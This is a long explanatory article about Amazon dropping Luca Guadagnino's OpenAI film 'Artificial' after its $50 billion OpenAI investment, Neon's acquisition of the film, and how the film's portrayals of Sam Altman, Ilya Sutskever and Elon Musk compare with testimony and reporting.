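Amazon dropped the film 16 weeks after the OpenAI deal. Some accounts put the gap at only days, which would make a link between the two look almost certain. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 27 February, and The Washington Times (2026) gave that date when it reported the withdrawal on 19 June. The negotiations had been public since 29 January, when Bloomberg published *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026). Amazon MGM therefore kept working on the film for months after its executives could have read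 about the deal in the news.

### What Amazon and OpenAI agreed

Amazon promised OpenAI $15 billion up front and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, the money was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment. The full $50 billion would therefore buy about 6% of the company.

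According to its filings with US regulators, Amazon could buy the remaining OpenAI shares whenever it liked, but had to buy them if OpenAI filed to list on the stock market or reached a milestone that the companies have kept secret. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the two companies ended. That agreement is not public.

In return, OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on top of an existing $38 billion contract. It also committed to using enough of Amazon's Trainium AI chips to draw about two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear power plants. AWS became the only outside cloud company that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's system for running teams of AI agents, and OpenAI agreed to help develop customised models for Amazon's products.

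OpenAI got cash and computing power, and Amazon got shares and a very large customer. OpenAI's new cloud commitment alone is twice the size of Amazon's investment, so Amazon had a reason to keep OpenAI happy well after buying the shares.

Amazon had not finished paying for its $50 billion investment in OpenAI when it dropped the film. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reported that Amazon paid $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, so at least $21.3 billion was outstanding on 19 June. Amazon disclosed on 31 July that the investment was complete, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Because Amazon owed the money, the unpaid balance gave OpenAI no obvious leverage over the studio, though the timing looks suspicious.

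### From a 2027 release to no release

In early May, Amazon MGM still planned to release the film. Page Six's *Explosive OpenAI film features unsympathetic portrayal of Sam Altman* (2026) said the studio was aiming for early 2027 to avoid competing with *The Social Reckoning*, which Sony was opening on 9 October. JoBlo's *Netflix and Focus Features pass on Luca Guadagnino's Artificial* noted that the delay surprised people because the film was nearly finished and would miss the awards for 2026 films. Amazon MGM had once hoped that "Artificial" would take Guadagnino back to the Oscars.

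Page Six also reported that neither Altman nor anyone else outside Amazon MGM had seen the film. If so, the studio held its test screenings over roughly the next six weeks. The New York Times reported in June, according to GeekWire, that Amazon MGM had tested the film in four markets. Variety's sources said audiences had liked it.

Amazon was looking for a buyer before the public knew it was dropping the film. Several studios saw the film on Wednesday 17 and Thursday 18 June, according to Ruimy (2026) in *A24, Netflix, Warner Bros. and Focus Pass on Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial'*. The news came out overnight, and Amazon issued its statement on Friday 19 June.

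The decision "shocked the filmmakers", the Times reported, but The People's Movies described Guadagnino as "unsurprised". He may have been shocked at first and less so after thinking about it for a week. In his first public comments on the matter, on 26 June, he said he couldn't say much "because we are right in the middle of this situation". He talked instead about his subject, which he described as a small oligarchy that exercises "truly radical control" over society, according to TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Movie 'Artificial'*.

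By 21 June, Netflix, A24 and Focus Features had turned the film down. The Express Tribune's *Mubi emerges as front-runner for Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial'* (2026), which relied on Variety, named the art-house streaming service and distributor Mubi as the likeliest buyer. Ruimy reported that Warner Bros. had also passed and that Neon was a possible contender.

On 30 June, Neon (2026) announced that it had acquired worldwide rights to the film from Amazon MGM. Neon is much smaller than the studios that turned the film down, but it released *Parasite* and *Anora*, which both won the Oscar for best picture, and its films received 18 Oscar nominations in 2026. It had never worked with Guadagnino before.

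When Neon bought the film, it already had several prestige films due that autumn. TheWrap guessed that Neon might give "Artificial" the Christmas Day slot it had set aside for Chloe Domont's *A Place in Hell*. Neon did choose Christmas Day, so the film will open in its first cinemas earlier than Amazon had planned.

### What Neon bought, and for how much

A studio that pays for a film usually owns it. If it decides not to release the film, it can shelve it and claim a tax loss, as Warner Bros. did with *Batgirl* in 2022. It can also sell the film and lose whatever it spent beyond the sale price. Amazon MGM had spent about $40 million on "Artificial", according to the Times.

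The buyer of worldwide rights can release the film in cinemas or license it to other distributors in individual countries. The buyer also covers the cost of advertising and distribution, which Dark Horizons' *More Details On NEON's "Artificial" Deal* put at about $20 million. In its announcement, Neon did not give a price or say whether Amazon would share in any profits.

Reports of the price conflict. Puck reported at the time of the sale that Neon had offered more than $20 million and outbid Mubi, which had lowered its offer after the other studios passed. That would make "Artificial" Neon's most expensive acquisition. Its previous record was the $15 million it paid for each of *Ferrari* and *Together*, according to Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino's AI-Themed "Artificial"*.

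About a week later, Page Six reported that Neon had given no minimum guarantee, an advance that a distributor pays for a film and then recovers from its earnings. Without one, Neon would have paid essentially nothing up front, as Film Stories' *Neon didn't have to pay a penny for the OpenAI drama* explained. Another Page Six source disputed that no money had changed hands but would not give a figure.

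Both accounts may be based on the same figure. Distributors' offers often include a promise to spend a certain amount on a film's release, so the $20 million offer Puck reported could be the $20 million Neon expected to spend on marketing and distribution, though this is only a guess. Amazon recovered perhaps half of its money if Puck was right, but if Page Six was right, it recovered nothing at first and may never recover anything.

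A free transfer would suggest that Amazon cared more about getting rid of the film than recovering its money, but it could equally mean that nobody was willing to pay much for it.

### The darker cut

In its statement of 19 June, Amazon expressed "utmost respect and admiration" for Guadagnino and said the film would be "better served if it were released by a different studio", but didn't explain why. A company would probably put out much the same statement whether it was worried about a business partner or disliked the film.

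A source whom World of Reel described as familiar with Amazon's thinking told Puck that the finished film was much darker than expected. Dark Horizons' *Amazon Dumps Guadagnino's OpenAI Film* specified that it was darker than both Rich's original script and the version Guadagnino had pitched. Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM, reportedly decided to drop it after watching a cut.

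The film probably did get darker, since Vulture reported the same change of tone. Vulture also reported that the production had gone over budget. But someone who knows Amazon's thinking may want Amazon to look good, and it is much less embarrassing to say that the film was too dark than that it was bad for Amazon's investment.

Amazon also can't have been very surprised that Altman came off badly. It had seen all the early versions of the script before Guadagnino joined, according to The Next Web's *Amazon has dropped its nearly finished Sam Altman film*. The drafts Belloni described in 2025 were already unflattering to Altman.

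People who had seen the film told Variety that Altman and Musk were its least sympathetic characters, the ones audiences would "like the least". Page Six had reported much the same in May. Studios have often done well with unlikeable lead characters. *The Social Network* made Mark Zuckerberg look dreadful, took more than $224 million and won three Oscars, as The Nation (2026) pointed out. Altman would also have had a weak case if he had sued in an American court. But an unflattering portrait of him is a much bigger problem for Amazon than for other studios, because Amazon has just invested $50 billion in his business.

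### The business tie

No public document or named witness shows that Amazon dropped the film because of OpenAI. The evidence is circumstantial, and the most striking part is the size of Amazon's investment in OpenAI, which was 1,250 times the film's budget. The Nation argued that even if "Artificial" became a summer blockbuster, it could never be worth nearly as much to Amazon as the investment, and that Amazon might have dropped it as a simple economic calculation. A small risk to the investment could outweigh everything the film might earn.

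OpenAI was also planning to list its shares, possibly before the end of 2026, which would probably make Amazon's stake more valuable. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* argued that both companies needed to avoid bad publicity so close to a listing. It quoted a leading agent who thought it "undoubtable" that the investment had influenced the decision, though the agent did not claim to have inside knowledge. TheWrap also asked ChatGPT, which answered that the timing strongly suggested a conflict of interest, but a chatbot's guess is even weaker evidence than the agent's opinion.

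After Amazon approved the film, and before it was finished, OpenAI became one of Amazon's largest customers. When Guadagnino started shooting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's partner Microsoft still had first refusal on supplying its computing power. Microsoft gave up that right in October, the month filming ended, and OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS in November.

The friendship between Altman and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, is a weaker explanation. Altman attended Bezos's wedding in Venice in June 2025, and Amazon MGM started filming "Artificial" the following month. If the friendship had been enough reason to drop the film, Amazon would presumably have dropped it then.

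TheWrap mentioned two cases in which technology companies or their owners interfered with media they control. Bezos told The Washington Post, which he owns, not to endorse Kamala Harris for president, and Apple cancelled Jon Stewart's talk show after its executives grew uncomfortable with how he covered subjects including China and AI. These cases make interference at Amazon easier to believe, but they are poor evidence about Hopkins's decision, which he reportedly made after watching the film.

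The sale also counts against the idea that Amazon wanted to suppress the film to protect OpenAI and Altman. Amazon could have shelved it permanently. Instead, it let Neon, a distributor with a strong record of winning awards, release the film sooner than planned and with a lot of free publicity. Amazon may only have wanted to keep its own name off the film.

### Was it just a bad bet?

Amazon also had ordinary reasons to doubt that "Artificial" would make money. Guadagnino's previous film for the studio, *After the Hunt*, had received poor reviews. *Project Hail Mary* was a hit for Amazon MGM in 2026, but *Mercy*, *Crime 101* and *Masters of the Universe* all failed to earn back their budgets. One agent who had read the script of "Artificial" called it "a big 'who cares' slog". *The Social Reckoning* was going to cover a similar subject, with a more famous company and a more famous screenwriter.

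The other studios' refusals are better evidence, since Netflix turned the film down even though it had no $50 billion investment in OpenAI to protect. *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Drew Mixed Reactions Following Secret Buyer Screenings* (Ruimy, 2026) reports that buyers who saw the film were divided. One executive told Vulture that it was a good satire but "more of a streaming movie than a theatrical play".

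Some buyers may have turned down "Artificial" for reasons other than money. An agent told Page Six that studios had become as nervous of big technology companies as they once were of offending China. If the agent was right, some buyers may have liked the film but wanted to avoid trouble with those companies. Page Six pointed to two other projects with uncertain prospects: a film about Musk by Darren Aronofsky and one by Ben Affleck and Matt Damon about how Peter Thiel helped destroy the gossip site Gawker.

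A bigger problem with the commercial explanation is that Amazon could have released the film on Prime Video, one of the world's largest streaming services, with very little advertising. By June it had already spent most of the $40 million and could not get it back by cancelling the release, so it only had to decide whether the film would earn more than the cost of releasing it. If executives thought the film was decent but would struggle in cinemas, streaming it would have been cheaper than giving it away and less embarrassing than publicly withdrawing it.

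The OpenAI investment probably played a part, because weak prospects might explain a quiet release but not why Amazon wanted a different company to release the film. The darker cut helps explain why the studio acted in June rather than February, since executives who had accepted an awkward script may have found the finished film much harder to accept. Hopkins may not have separated concerns about the film's prospects from concerns about the investment.

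### What Altman denied

On 5 October, the day of the New York premiere, Altman said he had nothing to do with Amazon's decision. Welch quoted him as saying, "I never spoke to Jeff Bezos about it". Stern (2026), in *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*, reported the same day that Altman had named something Garfield got right and a detail the film got wrong.

The denial covers Altman's own conduct and, specifically, any conversation with Bezos. Bezos was the obvious person to ask about because he and Altman are friends, but he no longer runs Amazon day to day. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, announced the partnership alongside Altman and said in February that they had been talking about it "for a while". If Altman had nothing to do with the decision, he presumably didn't raise the film with Jassy or Hopkins either, but he was less explicit about them.

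He was also speaking only for himself. Someone else at OpenAI could have complained to Amazon without his knowledge, though no report says anyone did. An OpenAI spokesman did not respond when TheWrap asked for comment in June.

Altman has an interest in denying that he interfered, but no published evidence contradicts him. Even if his denial is true, the main suspicion about Amazon remains, because its executives could have dropped the film to protect the investment without being asked. They knew how much money was at stake and had seen how the film portrayed him.

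## How the film portrays Altman, compared with the record

In "Artificial," Altman charms almost everyone he meets, misleads many of them and defeats the board that tries to remove him. Several of the real Altman's colleagues have accused him of similar dishonesty, some under oath. The film is less reliable on why the board fired him. Reviewers say it shows Altman and Sutskever splitting over the dangers of AI, but a director who voted to fire Altman and the lawyers who later investigated the firing agree that the board had stopped trusting him.

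### The seducer and the believer

The film criticizes Altman mostly through how he treats Sutskever. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, says that the story mainly follows Sutskever's point of view. The film opens in Toronto in 2003, when Sutskever, at 17, barges into Professor Hinton's classroom to correct his research. The two later work at Google, where Hinton wants to know that AI is safe before anyone builds the machines Sutskever dreams about. Altman notices that Sutskever feels unappreciated. According to Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, Altman offers him a company that will bring immeasurable benefits to humanity and also make its founders rich.

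Altman courts Sutskever partly through physical affection. The A.V. Club describes the camera closing in on Garfield's hand as Altman embraces the awkward Sutskever and welcomes him into the group. Altman then pushes OpenAI to grow at the expense of its ideals, and Sutskever has to stand up to his most vocal supporter. Yorke calls Altman Sutskever's "faux bestie" and likens their partnership to a pact with the Devil.

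Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, sees the film's Altman as a cult leader. Altman gets the whole company to chant "Feel the AGI!" around campfires and at keg parties, but clearly thinks he is the one to worship. Sutskever, absorbed in his laptop, is the last to notice.

Ruimy (2026), in *‘Artificial’ Screens …Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Social Network’ for AI*, reported on a private screening that April of an unfinished cut, just under two and a half hours long. The first half centered on Sutskever, and the focus then gradually moved to Altman. If Guadagnino kept that structure, viewers get to know Altman much as Sutskever does, and have time to be taken in by him.

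Reviewers disagree about how much the film's Altman lies. Cheshire calls him duplicitous, and Strange (2026) makes the same complaint in the headline *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*. But Yorke thinks he is the only consistent one among the film's many grifters, because "he never feigns benevolence". Perhaps he is open about wanting power but dishonest about nearly everything he does to get it. In *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, Gohil (2026) finds him harder to understand as the film goes on and considers that a strength.

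### Garfield's performance

Critics mostly loved Garfield's performance, and several compared his Altman to villains. Dellinger (2026) collected some of the first reviews in *The Reviews Are In*. The Hollywood Reporter called his Altman a "demon twink", using gay slang for a slim, boyish man, and saw a "glint of sociopathic madness" in his eyes. IndieWire described him as a cross between Regina George, the school bully in *Mean Girls*, and Agent Smith, the program that hunts people in *The Matrix*. Altman is gay, and these jokes rely on that rather heavily, though Adams thought the film itself barely hints at sex.

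The Financial Times critic expected Garfield to get an awards nomination and admired how he repeatedly seduces believers and sceptics, but thought "he lacks a certain spooky visionary vibe". Dellinger wondered whether Guadagnino and Garfield had left this out on purpose because they don't regard Altman as a visionary.

If so, it is a risky choice. The real Altman has persuaded investors to hand over tens of billions of dollars, largely by describing a future that they wanted to own. A film that leaves out this visionary side has to explain in some other way why so many clever people followed him. Garfield does so by making him likeable. ScreenAnarchy's reviewer, who disliked much of the film, thought that the script left Altman obscure but that Garfield made him convincing, and so charming that "you can't help but wish for him to love you".

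Viewers at the April screening disagreed about Garfield's portrayal of Altman. Ruimy reported that Garfield started out grounded and became more exaggerated as the film went on. Cheshire, who saw the finished version, considered Borisov the most realistic member of the cast and Barinholtz the most cartoonish, and placed Garfield halfway between them. Cheshire described the film's Altman as "a gifted leader and a quasi-sociopath".

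*In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) likens the film more to *The Wolf of Wall Street* than to *The Social Network*, which gave Zuckerberg a human motive, his resentment of people who looked down on him. The Altman of *Artificial*, whom Ryan calls "the dirtbag party boy", runs the future of humanity instead of a crooked brokerage.

### The film's claims and the documents

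The reviews and the full trailer contain eight claims about Altman that the public record can test, at least in part.

| In the film | In the record |
|---|---|
| Altman deceives colleagues and sets them against each other | Documented in testimony, with some details disputed |
| He wins Sutskever over with a false friendship | The recruitment is documented; the falseness is invented |
| He leads the staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" | Invented: Sutskever led the best-known real chant |
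| He puts speed ahead of safety | Disputed, with documents on both sides |
| His break with the board is about the dangers of AI | Disputed, and probably wrong |
| Sutskever is the last to see through him | Invented |
| He fights his way back and defeats the board | The campaign is documented; the showdown is probably invented |
| He has a bunker with guns on the walls | Invented, though he does prepare for disasters |

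### Did he lie to his colleagues?

In November 2023 the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not publish a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for the three outside directors at their request. The memo came to light two years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever's sworn questioning on 1 October 2025, which lasted nearly ten hours according to the blog post *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025). In the memo's first line, which the post quotes, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and pits them against one another. Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what he had thought the directors should do.

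Sutskever confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that the memo included screenshots of messages. Most of the screenshots came from Murati. When the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, she testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

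Toner had criticised Altman publicly two years before the trial. Fortune (2024) quoted her telling a podcast that Altman had for years been "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic.

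Some of the examples are more serious than others. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a small research preview built on a model that outsiders could already use, and hardly anyone there expected it to become famous, so the failure to warn the board looks more careless than deceitful. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement that made him no money, and it later transferred control to someone else. The campaign against Toner is the most damaging example because it involves a specific false statement. Altman reportedly told one director that another, McCauley, wanted Toner gone, but McCauley had not said that. He has apologised for handling his dispute with Toner badly, but not for lying.

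In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker that drew on memos by several OpenAI staff. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) says that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, wrote some of the memos, and quotes the reporters' summary of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". One insider told the magazine that Altman combined a powerful wish to be liked with a "sociopathic lack of concern" for the results of deceiving people. Cheshire describes Garfield's performance in similar terms.

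These witnesses are less independent of one another than they appear. Sutskever's memo relies so heavily on material from Murati that their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than a single account. He also repeated at least one claim he had not checked, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denies that the firm fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

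Toner, however, was describing her own dealings with Altman, and Amodei left OpenAI about three years before the firing. So at least three people, in different jobs and partly at different times, came to much the same conclusion. Amodei and Sutskever now run competing companies, so their accounts call for some caution. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose money by hurting it.

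The general charge is therefore well supported. The dialogue may be invented in scenes where Altman privately flatters one colleague and undermines another, but Sutskever and Murati both accused him of that kind of behaviour.

### Was he fired because AI is dangerous?

Gohil says Sutskever's growing fear of the technology brings him into conflict with Altman, though friendship and loyalty complicate the conflict. This explanation makes sense as drama, and it was also the most popular theory in November 2023, when Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*, and people online imagined that OpenAI had built something terrifying.

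According to Fortune, Toner disputed speculation that a technological advance had frightened the directors, and instead blamed a pattern of dishonesty that eroded their trust. Shear, the interim chief executive the directors appointed, said within days of the firing that the board did not fire Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's own investigation reached the same conclusion. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024. The lawyers found that the board's decision resulted from a breakdown in its relationship with Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Altman's critics and the company that reinstated him agree on little else, so this conclusion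 is about as well established as any fact about the firing.

Safety was still a factor, because some of the alleged lies were about it. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman told the board in late 2022 that an internal safety panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. That could alarm even a director who did not think GPT-4 could end the world, because the board's main job was to check that OpenAI built AI safely, and it could hardly do so if the chief executive's answers were unreliable.

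The film-makers seem to have combined two real stories. Sutskever feared what AI might do, and he wanted to remove Altman, but in his memo he gave Altman's dishonesty and management as his reasons for removing him.

### Candy Crush and the safety team

In the full trailer, as Strange describes it, Altman's team begs him to take safety more seriously, and the camera then reveals that he is playing Candy Crush on his phone. Strange also reports that Altman shouts, "I'm not a scientist!" That line is fair, since Altman dropped out of a computer science degree at Stanford and has never been a researcher. The Candy Crush detail appears to be invented. It better fits Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who played a video game while pitching to investors.

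The complaint behind the joke is serious. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received close to that amount. Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever, and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

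OpenAI was more patient at other times. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing it and making it safer before releasing it. Altman also asked Congress in 2023 to license the most powerful models. A reasonable person could conclude that he cared about safety but compromised on it when it became expensive, rather than that it bored him.

### Sutskever was not so innocent

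According to The A.V. Club, Borisov's Sutskever is too earnest to lie, even when OpenAI's future depends on it. ScreenAnarchy complained that by the second half he is little more than "personified idealism". The real Sutskever was shrewder and much more interesting in his 2025 testimony.

Bloomberg Government reported that Sutskever had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. In the deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after three directors left during 2023. He sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problem go away. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. A director who believes that the chief executive is manipulative has good reason to be discreet, so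 this secrecy doesn't make Sutskever a villain. But he distrusted Altman well before nearly all of the 700 or so colleagues who later signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

The film makes the same reversal with the "Feel the AGI!" chant, which it gives to Altman. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Sutskever led employees in the chant at the company's 2022 holiday party. Staff told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader, and that at a retreat he had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human values. Altman may well have joined in the chant at some point, but the film-makers, who like Sutskever and dislike Altman, still moved the strangest behaviour in the story from Sutskever to Altman.

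The film also seems to simplify how Altman and Sutskever came to work together. Altman did help recruit Sutskever from Google in 2015, and Google offered Sutskever far more money to stay. But Altman was still running Y Combinator during OpenAI's first years, while Brockman and Sutskever led the day-to-day work. It would have been hard for a part-time co-chair to build a cult around himself at that stage. The public evidence on whether Altman ever liked Sutskever consists of warm messages, including a 2024 farewell in which he called Sutskever a dear friend, though a screenwriter could interpret them as insincere.

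Sutskever's regret is harder to fit into a story about a manipulator and his victim. Three days after firing Altman, he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Anna Brockman, Greg's wife, had reportedly wept at the office, where Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding, and pleaded with him to change his mind. He later testified that an inexperienced board had rushed the firing, according to a summary by Particle News. He had also watched the board briefly discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He may have changed his mind because OpenAI was about to collapse, without deciding that he had been wrong about Altman.

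### How Altman won

Cheshire describes the last part of the film as Altman's "fast and successful campaign to turn the tables", with a climactic showdown between him, Sutskever and the board. Altman's power over people matters more and more as the film goes on.

The campaign was real, and Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. The showdown is more doubtful. The directors fired Altman on a short video call, and most of the later bargaining took place by phone, by message and through intermediaries. No public account includes a confrontation in which he faces them all down. Rich had to put the antagonists in a room together because few people would watch a film about five days of calls.

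The board also contributed more to its own defeat than this version suggests. The directors gave staff and investors no examples of what Altman had done, partly because they did not want to expose Murati as a source. Murati thought he had undermined her and hadn't always been truthful, but she still wanted him back and signed the staff letter. Many of the staff were making a sensible choice between a flawed chief executive and no company, but a film built around Altman's charm can easily make them look hypnotised.

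### The case for Altman

Altman's best defence is the WilmerHale review. Its lawyers accepted that the directors had the right to fire him but found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. If the film presents the accusations of the people who fired him without his side, Altman could fairly say that it repeats that last mistake. The lawyers found that the decision did not arise from concerns about money or misled investors, which is a significant point in favour of a chief executive accused of habitual lying.

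About 97% of OpenAI's employees then risked their jobs to get him back. They included some of the most sought-after engineers in the world, and they had worked with him far more closely than most of the directors had. Three researchers had resigned on the first night, before there was a petition. If Altman were as obviously awful as the character described in some of these reviews, someone at OpenAI besides Sutskever would presumably have said so.

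Altman has also accepted some blame for his firing. In a January 2025 blog post, he called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and said he wished he had done things differently. Garfield's character does not sound like someone who would write that, though a cynic might see the post as the kind of thing a charming manipulator would write.

Both parts of this defence have limits. The two directors who oversaw the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which doesn't say whether Altman told the truth. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" means the board could lawfully have kept him, and the same lawyers found that it could lawfully fire him. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

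The employees had not read Sutskever's memo, and they complained in their letter that the directors had given them no written evidence. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to survive if the company collapsed. Their letter is evidence that they wanted Altman to run OpenAI, but not of whether he lied to people in meetings they did not attend.

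The allegations came up again at the 2026 trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the accounts of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility on the witness stand. The lawyers had an obvious interest in making him look dishonest, but they were quoting people who had worked closely with him.

### What Altman says about the film

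Altman discussed "Artificial" in a Vanity Fair interview published on the day of the New York premiere. He had seen the trailer, which at that point meant the teaser, but not the finished film. "He did walk like me," he said of Garfield, whom he says he once waved to during filming. Stern also quotes him saying that the actor had "nailed your kind of quirky mannerisms". Gohil, who saw the whole film, also singled out the walk.

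Otherwise, he gave the makers little credit. "I don't think they're going for accuracy," he said. "They're trying to make a good movie and maybe it will be good." He corrected only one specific detail, the vault in the teaser: "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall."

Altman is probably right that he has no such room, since nobody has produced evidence of one. But he conceded that he has a "survivalist mindset" and that his ranch can run off the grid, which fits the emergency supplies he described to The New Yorker in 2016. The scene exaggerates a real and slightly embarrassing habit, but it is accurate enough in showing that Altman worries about civilisation collapsing.

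Altman also made an easy correction, disputing the decor of a bunker. In the published remarks Stern reports, he did not address the film's much more serious suggestion that he lies to the people closest to him. He could not have known from the teaser how the film handles the firing.

Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, made a better version of Altman's complaint in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*. The article argues that turning a great start-up drama into a Bond film without James Bond is less interesting than what really happened. The teaser came out the same day OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of flowing liquids that carries a million-dollar prize. A portrait of Altman as merely a salesman does not easily explain how the company he runs keeps doing things like that, even if other people do the science.

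### What Garfield thinks of him

Garfield's opinion of Altman got worse as he learned more, but he also expressed sympathy for him. At the premiere he spoke of the "heavy responsibility" of playing a living person and said he felt "a tremendous amount of compassion" for what that must be like for Altman. *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman* reports that he thought he and his colleagues had a deeper responsibility to the public and that they wanted to interrogate "who we are giving all of our autonomy, power, and data to".

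That is a reasonable aim for a drama, and it does not require every scene to have happened. But it makes the changes to Sutskever harder to excuse. Viewers deciding whether to trust the people building AI would learn more from a Sutskever who led the chants, plotted for a year and then lost his nerve than from one too pure to notice what was going on.

In August, Garfield told Esquire UK that he was glad to have played Altman and the professor in *After the Hunt*, but that his main feeling when he finished each part was "Thank God that's over". He said he prefers to be "a cosy guy".

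## How the film portrays Musk, compared with the record

Musk is a minor, comic character in "Artificial" who helps found OpenAI, funds it, tries to take it over and then leaves. The real Musk did try to take over OpenAI, but he worried about AI far more than the early script suggested. He and Altman were still fighting in court in 2026.

### A handful of scenes

Musk's role was already small in the 2025 script. The A.V. Club's *Screenplay for Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI movie reportedly features Elon Musk* quoted Belloni as saying that Musk appears in "a few scenes of villainy and comic relief". His part doesn't seem to have grown much since. *Artificial LFF review* (Wales, 2026) describes him as an early investor who "pops in and out" to see how OpenAI is getting on.

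Musk first appears as a recruiter. The A.V. Club says that Altman and a sceptical Musk court Sutskever, who is then at Google. Yorke calls Musk Altman's "insatiable patron" and sees the film's main conflict as the two of them against Sutskever and Hinton. In the unfinished cut that Ruimy heard about in April, Musk then tries to merge OpenAI with Tesla, fails, withdraws his support and more or less disappears from the story.

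In these few scenes, Musk's money makes OpenAI possible, and his exit leaves Altman with a company to run and bills to pay. Musk probably also makes Altman look better for a while, because a soft-spoken man who hugs people seems a safer choice than a loud one who wants to own everything. That contrast makes Sutskever's mistake easier to understand.

### Barinholtz's performance

Almost every critic found Barinholtz's performance as Musk broad, but they disagreed about whether that was a fault. Dellinger quoted Variety, which called it "an irresistible showbiz turn that lands just this side of caricature", and the Financial Times, which compared it far less favorably to "a ready-made 'Saturday Night Live' parody". IndieWire called the character an "alpha dweeb who's wearing his own skin like a too-small t-shirt". Dellinger defended the performance, asking how else anyone could play a human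 cartoon.

Cheshire, who admired the film, thought the portrayal of Musk was "so broad it almost doesn't work". ScreenAnarchy's review called the parody "especially jarring" and blamed Rich for abandoning nuance in the script. Wales considered Barinholtz the film's biggest weakness, mostly because of his ridiculous facial expressions. Wales laughed anyway, but wasn't sure Guadagnino wanted the audience to laugh.

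Audiences seem to have enjoyed the film's Musk. The blog One Mann's Movies (2026) reported that people at a London Film Festival screening laughed every time the character came into the room. It also singled out his barked line, "I'm not good at waiting". Gohil called him "an absolute delight".

The objection to the performance is partly about fairness. Garfield's Altman is frightening because viewers can feel how persuasive he is, but nobody describes Barinholtz's Musk that way. The real Musk persuaded some of the world's best AI researchers to leave well-paid jobs for a charity, and a viewer who sees only a buffoon will struggle to understand why they listened to him.

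### Who paid for OpenAI?

The idea for OpenAI came at least as much from Altman as from Musk. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that somebody would build advanced AI anyway and that it would be better if Google did not build it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

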